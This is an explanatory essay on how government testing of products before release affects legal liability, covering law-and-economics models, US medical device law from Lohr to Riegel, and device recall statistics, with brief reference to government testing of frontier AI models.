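# Government testing of high-stakes products before release, and its effect on liability

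## How government testing and liability interact

Before a dangerous product goes on sale, a regulator may examine it, attach conditions or keep it off the market. Economists call this *ex ante* regulation. After an injury, a court may order the maker to compensate the victim, which is *ex post* liability. Most hazardous industries are subject to both. For example, an American drug company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective, and patients it later injures may still sue.

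A firm whose product has passed a government review can argue in court that experts have already judged it safe enough, so a jury should not judge it again. Courts and legislatures have accepted that argument in some industries and rejected it in others. Where they accept it, the injured person bears costs that the firm would otherwise have paid. The question has gained new interest because governments now test frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) before release, and some proposals would protect the developers of tested models from lawsuits. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and security equipment have worked under similar arrangements for years.

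### What "testing" can mean

People use the word for arrangements that give a government very different powers.

Under an approval system, a firm cannot sell a product until an agency agrees that it is safe enough. The firm has to produce the evidence, and the agency judges the product itself. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how the FDA requires three phases of clinical trials for a new drug and then reviews the results. The riskiest medical devices go through a comparable review, premarket approval (PMA).

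Certification is narrower than approval. An examiner compares the product with a written standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate when it finds that an aircraft or engine design meets its rules. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify some products before sale. Certification can also be a condition of sale, so it may block a product just as approval does. But a product can be certified despite a hazard that the drafters of the standard did not foresee.

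Finally, government experts may test a product and report their findings without any power to block its release. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, works this way. Any change afterwards depends on the developer or on some other law. Government testing of AI models is usually called pre-deployment evaluation, whether or not the government can block release, so the term alone does not show how much control a government has.

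### Grounds for suing

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if he took less care than the courts require, a level known as due care. Negligence is more common; courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

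In simple models, strict liability and negligence both lead a firm to take the right amount of care if courts make no mistakes and the firm can pay damages. But under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how much to sell. Shavell adds that the same problem arises with anything a court would struggle to include in a standard of care, such as research and development.

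Product liability covers three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item that departs from its intended design. A design defect affects every unit. A failure to warn means that the maker did not tell users about a danger it should have disclosed. American lawyers call liability for all three "strict", but the label is misleading for design defects, where the test is close to asking whether the maker was careless. As Sharkey points out, the dominant test weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. Some courts also require proof that a reasonable alternative design existed. The duty to warn can be broad. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that makers of equipment such as pumps and turbines could have to warn about asbestos parts added later, since the equipment maker is often better placed to give the warning.

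Government review matters more for some of these claims than for others. A regulator who has approved a design and the wording of its label has already considered much of what a jury would consider, but could not have considered a flaw in one unit that leaves the factory a year later.

### How a review can change a lawsuit

In the United States, government testing can affect liability most drastically through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Most product suits rest on state law, so preemption can end a case before a jury hears it. It is an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to raise it.

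Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains such a clause for medical devices but not for drugs. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court applied the clause to bar most suits over devices with premarket approval (PMA). Sharkey argues that courts consider how thoroughly the agency reviewed the device as well as the statute's wording. A full PMA review took about 1,200 hours on average. The shorter route, 510(k) clearance, took about 20 hours and required only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Suits over cleared devices generally survive. So do parallel claims, which are state suits that enforce a duty identical to a federal one.

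Even without an express preemption clause, a firm can argue implied preemption. The court then asks whether the state claim is irreconcilable with the federal requirement or would obstruct its purpose. Sharkey proposes that courts consult the agency on this question and let a suit proceed if it rests on evidence of risk that the agency had not considered. This is not settled law, but it would create an attractive incentive, because firms would gain protection by giving the regulator evidence of risk.

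A regulatory compliance defence is a weaker claim. The firm argues that it should not be liable, or that the court should presume it was careful, because it followed the regulator's rules. American courts have mostly resisted this defence. Under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential statement of the law by the American Law Institute, breaking a safety rule makes a product defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses. Following the rule is only evidence that a jury may weigh. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, the drafters kept close to older case law and declined to give compliance more weight, although critics of the tort system had pressed for it. Pennsylvania is even harsher on firms. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Justice Mundy, announcing the judgment of the state's Supreme Court, concluded that evidence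 of compliance with government or industry standards is inadmissible in strict liability trials.

Legislatures can be more generous to firms than courts are. They can write a safe harbour, which reduces or removes liability for firms that meet stated conditions. Or they can impose a cap, which lets victims sue but limits what the firm owes. Losses above the cap fall on the victims unless someone else, such as the taxpayer, covers them.

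Even where no special rule applies, test results may be used as evidence in court. A firm whose product did well will want to show the results to the jury, in states that allow it. A claimant will want to show bad results, because a government tester's warning before release is good evidence that the maker knew of the danger. Sharkey notes that an AI developer's choices, including how it tested its models, could support a claim against it. Government testing can therefore affect liability even when the tester cannot block a release, and a firm that expects bad results has a reason to want them kept confidential.

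### When each tool works better

Whether a government review should reduce liability depends on what liability was contributing. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the danger, whether the firm could pay in full for the harm, whether it would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

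Liability works well when a man chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. No agency could know much about that tree, the culprit is obvious, and he can probably pay. The conditions are nearly reversed in a nuclear accident or mass exposure to a carcinogen. The losses may exceed anything the firm owns, and a cancer that appears decades later is hard to trace to its source. Liability has an advantage in running costs because nobody spends anything on it until harm occurs. But it is expensive when used. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

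A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the argument into algebra. A firm spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society wants the lowest total of care and expected harm:

*x + p(x)h*

The firm faces a suit only with probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. So it minimises something smaller:

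*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

If *q* is below 1, or *y* is below *h*, the firm takes too little care. The regulator cannot observe each firm's *h*, so he must set one standard for all firms, which will be too strict for the safer ones and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

The legal routes described above fit into this formula. Preemption sets *q* to zero for the claims it bars. A compliance defence lowers *q* to the extent that courts accept it. A cap replaces *y* with a figure the legislature chose.

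Shavell works through an example in which firms could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, spread evenly across that range. If regulation is the only tool, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. In both cases, using the two tools together is better still, and the best standard falls to $70 and $76 respectively, because the more dangerous firms will spend more than the minimum anyway for fear of suits. When firms have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the standard does better than liability alone, and liability is too weak to add anything to it, so the best standard remains $86.12.

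The regulator can set the minimum standard as low as $70 only because liability still gives firms a reason to exceed it. If meeting the standard brought immunity, every firm would stop at $70, which is less care than a regulator acting alone would have demanded. Shavell observed that American law generally did not grant such immunity and that regulatory requirements seemed to be minimal. He took this as rough evidence that practice matched the theory, but warned against reading too much into the match.

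An extension of the model is more relevant to testing because it considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that firms do not. In the version of the example with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard alongside liability rises from $70 to $81 if the harm is $10,000 greater than firms expect, and falls to zero if it is $10,000 smaller. The model assumes that the regulator does not pass this knowledge on, perhaps because it is too technical. By contrast, an evaluator without the power to block a release depends on firms understanding its findings and having enough at stake to act on them.

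*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) also supports using regulation and liability together, but because firms do not know how much care a court will later demand, rather than because of bankruptcy or missing lawsuits. In the working-paper version (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987), the firm minimises *C(x) + A(x)R(x)*, where *C* is the cost of precaution, *A* the expected accident losses, and *R* the probability that a court will find the precaution inadequate.

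When a firm is unsure of the legal standard, extra precaution both reduces accident losses and improves its chance of escaping liability for the accidents that remain. If the firm is only slightly unsure, a little more care can greatly improve that chance, so it tends to take too much care. If it is very unsure, each extra step improves the chance only a little, and the firm may escape liability even if it does less, so it takes too little care. Kolstad and colleagues mention genetic engineering as a field with great uncertainty of this kind, and car accidents as one with little.

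Under a minimum safety standard, a firm knows that no court will accept less care. In the model, this always raises precaution, which is welcome if the firm was doing too little and wasteful if it was already doing too much. When regulation and liability are used together, the regulator should normally set the minimum below the ideal level of care, because the remaining uncertainty about the courts pushes firms above the minimum. The paper calls this result startling. It depends on the assumption that a court may require more than the regulator did, and the paper notes that no court at the time accepted compliance as a complete defence to negligence.

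Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title as the original paper, *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, described its result as a conjecture and set out to complete the proof. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* later argued for using both, starting from the fact that damages cannot fully compensate for death or serious injury. I would not rely on any one of these models for a precise standard, but in all of them a safety rule and the threat of a lawsuit can serve different purposes.

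### A worked example

Suppose a product has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million harm, and a $60,000 precaution would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution saves $100,000 in expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, a firm that expects to pay for half the harm it causes would save only $50,000, so it would skip the precaution.

A negligence rule would work better here. The firm would expect to pay half of a $200,000 loss if it skipped the precaution but would owe nothing if it took the precaution, so spending $60,000 to avoid $100,000 makes sense. This depends on a court being able to identify the missing precaution and fault the firm for omitting it, which is hard with a new technology. The rest of the example assumes strict liability.

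A regulator can fix the problem by making the precaution a condition of passing a test. Suppose a second precaution, which the test does not check, costs $10,000 and removes another 0.6 percentage points of risk, worth $60,000. A firm that pays for half its harms would save $30,000, so it would take this precaution without being required to. If passing the test shielded it from all liability, the firm would save nothing by taking the precaution.

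| Arrangement | Precautions taken | Chance of harm | Expected cost to firm | Expected cost to victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test; firm pays half | $10,000 one only | 1.4% | $80,000 | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Test with full shield | $60,000 one only | 1.0% | $60,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Test; firm still pays half | Both | 0.4% | $90,000 | $20,000 | $110,000 |

With these invented figures, the shielded test lowers the chance of harm but still leaves society slightly worse off than no test. The firm gains $20,000, so it has good reason to ask for the arrangement. If the unchecked precaution prevented less than $50,000 of expected harm, the shielded test would be better than no test. A shield reduces safety less when the test covers more of the danger, though victims go uncompensated either way.

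Two questions therefore apply to every case. The first is whether the firm, its insurer, the victim or the public pays for harm after the review. The second is what access the government's examiners had to the product and the firm's data, and whether they could require a different design or warning, or refuse or withdraw permission to sell.

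## Medical device approval and the right to sue

In the United States, premarket approval (PMA) blocks most lawsuits over a medical device's design, whereas 510(k) clearance generally does not. Because PMA is the most thorough review and applies to the riskiest devices, some of the patients who face the most serious harm have little basis for suing.

### Why Congress acted in 1976

Until 1976, a firm could sell a new medical device in the United States without FDA review. The agency had reviewed new drugs since 1938, but it could act only against devices that were adulterated or misleadingly labelled. Congress wrote that rule partly with "quack machines" in mind. By the 1970s surgeons were implanting pacemakers and artificial heart valves, and some of these devices failed.

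The most notorious failure was the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women used between 1970 and 1974. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), cited a House report that linked the device to 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages by mid-1975. By early 1976, users had filed more than 500 lawsuits seeking over $400 million. Manufacturers had also recalled 23,000 pacemakers since 1972, and a Senate report attributed 512 deaths to heart valves.

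California began requiring premarket approval of medical devices in 1970, and 13 state statutes governed devices by 1976. That year, Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which gave the FDA power to review devices before sale and limited what states could require. No one in the recorded debates proposed ending injury suits, but the limit on states was loosely worded, and the Supreme Court did not decide how far it extended until 2008.

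### Device classes and the shortcut

The Amendments sort devices by risk. Class I covers products such as elastic bandages, which have to meet only general rules on matters like labelling. Class II, which includes powered wheelchairs, adds special controls such as performance standards. Class III, which includes replacement heart valves, is for devices that sustain life, matter greatly to health or pose a potentially unreasonable risk, if lesser controls would not give enough assurance of safety. A new Class III device is supposed to go through premarket approval.

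Congress could not take every existing device off the market while the FDA reviewed it, so devices sold before 1976 could stay until the agency called for an application. About 1,700 generic device types benefited, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2012). This would have given old products an advantage over new competitors, so Congress also let firms sell a new device if it was substantially equivalent to an old one, which is the origin of 510(k) clearance.

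The shortcut soon became the normal route because the FDA could not keep up with full reviews. According to a 1983 House report cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced since 1976 had reached the market as substantial equivalents. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices of all kinds through the shortcut and approved 32 after full review.

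### What the FDA sees before approval

A PMA application usually fills several volumes. The firm must submit full reports of every study of the device's safety and effectiveness that it knows of or should know of. It must also list the components and materials, explain how the device works, describe the manufacturing methods and controls, and provide the proposed label. The FDA can ask for samples. The Department of Justice explained in its *Riegel* brief that the firm must also show that the device meets any performance standard that would apply if it were in Class II, or justify the difference.

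The firm runs the tests, and FDA reviewers judge the results. The FDA's *PMA Application Contents* requires separate sections for laboratory studies and clinical investigations. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* warns that incomplete or inaccurate applications have led to delays and refusals.

Within 15 calendar days of receiving an application, FDA staff check whether any required part is missing. They then decide whether the technical content is complete enough to review. During the full review, the agency can demand more data and consult a panel of outside experts. The firm can ask for a meeting around day 100.

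To approve a device, the FDA must find a "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective for the uses on its label. The agency must weigh probable benefits against probable harms, so an approved device can still carry serious risks. Under a related procedure for humanitarian devices, the FDA approved a pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children using it survived.

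The FDA can also refuse the application, attach conditions to an approval, or send a letter explaining what the firm would have to change. After approval, the firm needs permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that would affect safety, although it can make some safety improvements before the agency has replied. The firm must also report new studies, deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. If the agency concludes that the device is unsafe as labelled, it must withdraw approval.

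### What the FDA sees before clearance

A firm seeking 510(k) clearance notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling its device. It chooses an existing product, called a predicate, and argues that its own device is equivalent. Texas Christian University's guide *Contents of a 510(k) Premarket Notification* (2024) lists the device's name, classification, description, intended use and label among the required contents, along with the comparison with the predicate. The FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* adds specifications and performance. Current FDA guidance treats a description of the firm's tests and their results as essential. The firm must also declare that, to the best of its knowledge, its submission is true and omits nothing material.

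The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it qualifies. If the technology differs, the firm must provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA can reject the comparison or ask for more information.

If the predicate, the older device used for comparison, was dangerous, an equivalent new device may be just as dangerous and still qualify for clearance. The Supreme Court's figures for average review time, 20 hours for clearance and 1,200 for approval, came from a 1987 congressional hearing, and the Court was still citing the larger one in 2008. They are a poor guide to how long reviews take now, but the difference between them greatly influenced the law.

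### The preemption clause

Under 21 U.S.C. 360k(a), a state may not impose a medical device requirement that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements for that device. The ban covers requirements relating to safety, effectiveness or anything else that the federal requirements address. The FDA can exempt a state rule that is stricter than the federal one or that meets a compelling local need.

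This clause blocks a lawsuit only if the FDA's review created a federal requirement for the particular device and the duty that the patient accuses the firm of breaking counts as a state requirement. The wording of the clause does not settle whether either condition is met.

### *Lohr*: clearance leaves suits alone

In October 1982, Medtronic notified the FDA that it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The agency cleared it on 30 November. Lora Lohr, who depended on a Medtronic pacemaker, received one of these leads in 1987. It failed at the end of 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. She and her husband sued Medtronic in Florida, alleging that it had used defective materials and had failed to warn of the problem despite knowing of earlier failures.

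Medtronic argued that clearance had made the lead's design a federal requirement, since the company could not change it freely afterwards. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the FDA had compared the lead with older products but had never formally reviewed its safety, and so had not required any particular design. The agency had warned Medtronic by letter that clearance was not approval and that presenting it as approval would be misleading. In addition, makers of pre-1976 devices had always faced suits over bad designs, and Congress had created clearance to let newcomers compete on the same terms.

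The claims about manufacturing and warnings also survived. Federal rules covered both subjects, but they were very general and applied to almost every device. For example, they required a factory to have suitable buildings and a quality assurance programme. The FDA had not weighed the risks and benefits of this particular lead and settled on a specific instruction, so a state's equally general duty of care did not interfere with any such decision.

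Parallel claims also originate in *Lohr*. The Court reasoned that damages for breaking a state duty that matches a federal one give the firm another reason to obey the existing requirement and do not add a new one.

The justices disagreed on whether a state's negligence law was a "requirement". Justice Stevens, writing for four of them, expected that the clause would preempt few such duties, if any. Justice Breyer joined them in letting Lohr's suit proceed but disagreed about negligence law. He gave the example of a federal rule requiring a two-inch wire in a hearing aid. The clause would stop a state agency from requiring a one-inch wire, so he reasoned that it should also stop a jury from holding the manufacturer liable for not using one. Four other justices shared Breyer's reading, which made a majority for the view that lawsuits could impose requirements. This did not affect the outcome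 for Lohr because the FDA had set no specific requirement for her lead.

### *Buckman*: deceiving the FDA

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned a firm accused of misleading the FDA to get its product cleared. AcroMed made screws and plates for spinal surgery. The FDA refused clearance in 1984 and 1985, the second time because the device posed risks that other spinal devices did not. AcroMed and its consultant, Buckman, then split the device into its parts, renamed them and asked to sell them for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA agreed in February 1986.

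Surgeons put the screws in patients' spines anyway. American doctors may use a legally sold device for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed, a practice known as off-label use. About 2,300 suits followed, and many alleged that the companies had lied about the intended use and that the screws would otherwise never have reached the market.

The Court held that federal law impliedly preempted these fraud-on-the-FDA claims. The agency can investigate fraud itself, seize products, seek fines and refer firms for prosecution, and the Court thought the agency needed freedom to choose how to respond. If juries in 50 states could punish the same statements, some firms might not seek clearance for devices with useful off-label purposes. Others might send the agency large numbers of documents it did not want, in case a jury later decided that they had disclosed too little. The federal government supported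 the company in the Department of Justice's *Buckman Company v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* brief.

Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that these claims should fail, but on narrower grounds. The FDA knew about the alleged fraud and had left the screws on the market, so the patients could not show that it would have kept the screws off the market if it had been told the truth. He would have let a suit go ahead if the agency had found fraud and removed the product. He objected that the majority's approach would leave people injured by such fraud with no remedy for it, even when a suit would not harm the agency. The government had accepted a similar position in 1994.

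Under *Buckman*, punishing a firm for misleading the reviewers is mostly the reviewers' job. A patient could still sue AcroMed by arguing that a cleared screw was badly designed. The ruling matters for any system in which reviewers rely on the firm's own data.

### *Riegel*: approval blocks most suits

In 1996, Charles Riegel had an operation to widen a coronary artery after a heart attack. His doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter that the FDA had approved in 1994. The label advised against using it in arteries as diseased and calcified as Riegel's, and warned against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst the fifth time. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife Donna sued under New York law, and she continued the case after he died.

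On these facts, Medtronic might well have won at trial. Instead it argued that the suit could not go to trial, and the Supreme Court agreed, 8 to 1.

Justice Scalia's opinion first identified the federal requirement that had been missing in *Lohr*. In a PMA review, the FDA examines the safety of one particular device, and the firm must then make it almost exactly as the application described. The approved specifications were therefore requirements "applicable to the device". Clearance, by contrast, exempts a device from that safety review.

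Scalia then considered whether a state "requirement" under the clause included duties enforced through negligence and strict liability suits. Five justices in *Lohr* had already read the word that way, and the Court had read similar words in tobacco and pesticide laws to include such duties. Scalia also argued on policy grounds that a safer catheter might be less effective, and that a jury would see the patient the design had injured but not the patients it had saved. The FDA's experts had to consider both. He thought it would be odd to stop state regulators from overruling the agency while leaving juries free to do it.

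This is a little unfair to juries, since the usual test for a design defect asks them to weigh a product's risks against its usefulness. But the people who benefited from a design do not appear in court. Stevens, who had written for the plurality in *Lohr*, did not join this part of the opinion. He agreed that the clause's wording covered the Riegels' claims, but thought Congress had never intended it to.

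Ginsburg's dissent was mainly about what Congress intended. Congress passed the Amendments to protect patients after a series of disasters, and it knew that hundreds of Dalkon Shield users were suing. She argued that it would have been strange for Congress to take away later patients' right to sue without mentioning it or offering any other compensation. In her view, Congress wrote the clause to control state approval systems such as California's. Her best comparison was with new drugs, which the FDA reviews at least as rigorously as devices, yet patients had been suing drug companies for decades. The majority replied that Congress could have treated drugs and devices alike but had written a preemption clause only for devices.

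Ginsburg's account of the history was stronger, as even Stevens accepted. She also argued that approval would still be useful to a firm without preemption. The firm could try to prove an actual conflict between the patient's claim and the FDA's decision, or present the approval to a jury as evidence of due care. Under the majority's reading, the firm needed neither argument, however strong the patient's case was.

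In her dissent, she also noted that the case did not involve a defect discovered after approval. Several justices had asked about such defects at the hearing. When Justice Kennedy asked whether a firm that found a better design in its own laboratory would have to tell the FDA, Medtronic's lawyer said he did not think so, but that the market might give the firm a reason to improve the product.

### What a patient can still claim

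*Riegel* still allows parallel claims. Suppose the FDA approves a wire with a coating of a certain thickness. If the factory makes the coating thinner and the wire breaks, the patient can sue, because the firm has violated both the federal specification and its ordinary duty of care. If the coating matches the approved thickness but proves too thin for long use, the clause blocks a claim that the firm should have made it thicker, because that claim would add to the federal requirement.

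*Buckman* further limits patients' suits. The patient must show that the firm breached a federal requirement, but cannot rely on a duty that exists only because of federal law. This makes it difficult to sue a firm for failing to report injuries to the FDA, because the patient must show that the failure also breached a duty under state law.

The Supreme Court did not explain in *Riegel* how to apply the exception, because the Riegels had raised it too late. The lower courts have disagreed most about manufacturing defects. Some accept a claim that the firm broke the FDA's general rules on good manufacturing practice. But a rule that requires, for example, an adequate quality programme leaves room for judgement, so a jury that decides what was adequate could be adding its own standard. At least one federal appeals court has held such claims preempted. A patient has a stronger case if they can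 identify a departure from the device's own approved specifications.

Many patients cannot identify a violation of federal requirements when they first sue, because the firm still holds the factory's records. Yet the Supreme Court's decisions in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) require a complaint to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible before the plaintiff can demand documents. The Congressional Research Service quotes a judge on the Eighth Circuit appeals court who complained that the combination of these obstacles had ended "over two hundred potentially meritorious lawsuits on a technicality".

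A law review study described in the same report examined 75 lower-court rulings on approved devices after *Riegel*. The courts found preemption in 77.3% of them, counting cases dismissed because the complaint lacked detail. In the other 17, the surviving claims concerned manufacturing defects (the largest group), unapproved design changes, or express promises the firm had made to customers. Written rulings do not include suits that settled or that lawyers declined to bring, so the share of injured patients who lost their remedy could be higher or lower.

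### The FDA changes its mind

For most of this period, the FDA did not think its reviews should block lawsuits. It argued in *Lohr* that the clause generally did not bar injury suits. In 1997 its chief counsel, Margaret Porter, wrote that even the most thorough review could miss problems, and that ending suits would remove "a significant layer of consumer protection".

The agency had once regarded premarket approval as a minimum standard to which state law could add, but it reversed its position under President George W. Bush. It supported preemption in a Tennessee case in 2003 and, the next year, in *Horn v. Thoratec*, a federal appeal over an approved heart device. Its lawyers argued that the review was so detailed that approval was "a ceiling as well as a floor", and they cited court decisions since *Lohr* that had also favored preemption.

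The FDA changed its position too late for that alone to explain the law. The *Riegel* majority said the statute was clear enough to decide the case without relying on the agency's view, and that it might have given the new position less weight anyway because of the reversal. In *Lohr*, by contrast, the Court had relied heavily on FDA regulations. Ginsburg thought the older, longer-held position deserved more respect.

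President Obama told agencies in 2009 to claim preemption only where they had a sound legal basis. The FDA reviewed its past statements and in 2011 withdrew a preemption argument it had made in a rule on drug and device labels. This did not undo *Riegel*, because the Court considers the statute clear and only Congress could change it.

### Why Congress did not reverse *Riegel*

Representative Frank Pallone and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Medical Device Safety Act in 2009. It would have added a sentence to the preemption clause providing that the clause did not affect a person's liability for damages under state law. The change would have taken effect as if Congress had enacted it in 1976, and would have applied to suits already under way.

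State attorneys general, consumer groups and the main association of plaintiffs' lawyers were among those who supported the Riegels or wanted the ruling reversed. A former FDA chief counsel and the American Tort Reform Association opposed the bill, which the association called an economic stimulus for injury lawyers. The device industry argued more generally that verdicts in different states would undermine a single national standard and discourage firms from developing useful products.

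A House subcommittee held a hearing, but neither chamber voted on the bill. In 2010 its wording went into a larger FDA reform bill, which also stalled in committee. No single reason for the failure is documented. The Senate bill lost its sponsor when Kennedy died in August 2009, and the Republican victory in the 2010 House elections made a new attempt less likely to succeed. No one had reintroduced the proposal by January 2012.

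Congress could have left *Riegel* in place and compensated injured patients another way. For childhood vaccines, it created a no-fault federal programme, from which people must seek compensation before they can sue the manufacturer. It has created no equivalent for approved devices.

### Two recalls compared

The FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a lead for implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Medtronic recalled the lead in 2007 because its thin wires could fracture, causing needless shocks or preventing a needed one. The FDA cleared the ASR, a metal hip replacement made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, as equivalent to earlier hip implants. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation to replace it.

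Both groups of patients had a recalled product inside them and might face surgery to remove it. The law treated them very differently:

| What the patient alleges | Sprint Fidelis lead (approved) | ASR hip (cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| The design was unsafe | Barred | Can proceed |
| The label should have carried a stronger warning | Barred | Can proceed |
| The factory departed from the required specifications | Can proceed with enough detail; courts differ on how much | Can proceed |
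| The firm deceived the FDA | Barred | Barred |

A patient with a DePuy hip who proved a defect could seek the cost of further treatment, lost earnings and compensation for pain, within the limits of state law. DePuy faced thousands of such claims and settled for billions of dollars. A patient with a Medtronic lead could seek the same kinds of damages only by showing that Medtronic had broken a federal requirement, and courts dismissed most of these suits. Medtronic later settled many of the claims for a fraction of what DePuy paid, with patients who had much less chance of winning in court.

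The gap partly reflects differences in the injuries and the number of claimants, as well as the law. *Lohr* is a closer comparison because it also concerned a Medtronic heart lead. The FDA had cleared the lead but not approved it, so Lohr could sue over its design and warnings.

The FDA can order a firm to repair or replace a dangerous device or refund its price. But the plurality in *Lohr* noted that the agency rarely used this power, that patients apparently had no right to invoke it, and that it did not cover compensation for injuries. A refund for a broken lead would not cover the operation to remove it. The patient, a health insurer or a public programme pays for that operation unless the manufacturer agrees to.

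## How well device review works, and what firms did once protected

A recall is a sign that a device reached patients with a problem that the FDA's review did not prevent. The review's successes are harder to count, because a dangerous device kept off the market leaves no injuries to record. The closest thing to a count comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A systematic review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, gives the GAO's figures for 2003 to 2007. Under the stricter review, the FDA approved 78% of the 217 original PMA applications it evaluated. Under the lighter one, it cleared 90% of the 13,199 510(k) submissions for Class I and II devices. These figures do not show how many of the unsuccessful devices were dangerous, and they leave out any devices that firms did not submit because they expected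 a refusal.

### Recalls by review route

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA placed in its most serious category, for devices with a reasonable chance of causing serious health problems or death. Eighty (71%) involved devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k), and eight involved devices exempt from review. Thirteen of the 80 cleared devices were in Class III, which is supposed to go through full review (PMA). Zuckerman and colleagues suggested that PMA might have exposed some of the risks sooner, though trials of the usual size could have missed them.

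The 71% figure is a poor guide to which review works better, because it leaves out how many devices took each route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) provides those counts. It covers every device that the FDA cleared or newly approved from 2008 to 2017 and follows each one to the end of 2019.

| | Cleared through 510(k) | Approved through PMA |
|---|---|---|
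| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a recall in the most serious category | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a most-serious recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Dubin and colleagues tested the hypothesis that cleared devices were more likely to be recalled than approved ones, and found the opposite. They estimated hazard ratios, which compare recall rates while allowing for time on the market. The rate for approved devices was 2.74 times the rate for cleared devices for any recall (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44) and 7.30 times for the most serious recalls (4.39 to 12.13). Cleared devices still made up 97% of all recalled devices, and the most serious recalls involved 216 cleared devices and 16 approved ones, because 99% of all devices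 were cleared.

Recall rates also don't show that PMA makes devices less safe, because the FDA sends the most hazardous products to full review and more often requires further studies of them afterwards. There are therefore more faults to find and more chances of finding them. Of the 16 approved devices with a recall in the most serious class, 11 were heart devices. In orthopaedics, by contrast, approved devices were recalled less often (1 of 24) than cleared ones (578 of 5,375), although 24 devices are too few to support a conclusion. Recall rates also vary widely within a single route. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 6.2% of 3,194 cleared plastic-surgery devices, whereas the rate for cleared radiology devices in Dubin's data was 16%.

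Cleared and approved devices are also hard to compare because they are counted differently. A firm that significantly changes a cleared device has to file a new 510(k), and the new version counts as a separate device. A firm that changes an approved device files a supplement to its PMA, and the FDA lists any later recall under the original approval. Dubin and colleagues followed the FDA and counted only original PMAs. They suspect that earlier studies, which had found cleared devices riskier, counted supplements too. Somberg and colleagues, for example, counted nearly 6,000 approved devices over nine years.

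Neither method is obviously right. Studies have found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per approved device, and some supplements cover changes as small as a new label. If each of Dubin's 310 approvals covered seven genuinely different versions, and each serious recall affected only one of them, the rate would be 16 in 2,170, or 0.7%, about the same as for cleared devices.

A better test would put the same kind of device through both systems. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes close by comparing device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II, such as soft contact lenses, with similar types that it did not move. Reports of serious harm did not increase by a statistically significant amount, although the paper's preferred estimate suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalisations.

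Rogers estimates that after the change, the share of reports involving serious harm tended to rise for device types less than about 30 years old and to fall for older ones. We would expect this if full review is most useful while engineers are still learning how a product fails. I would treat the 30-year figure as very rough, since the relationship with age is only marginally significant when Rogers uses the number of serious events instead of their share (p = 0.076). The result also may not hold for devices still in Class III, because the FDA reclassifies a device type only when it thinks lighter rules are enough.

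### The trials behind approvals

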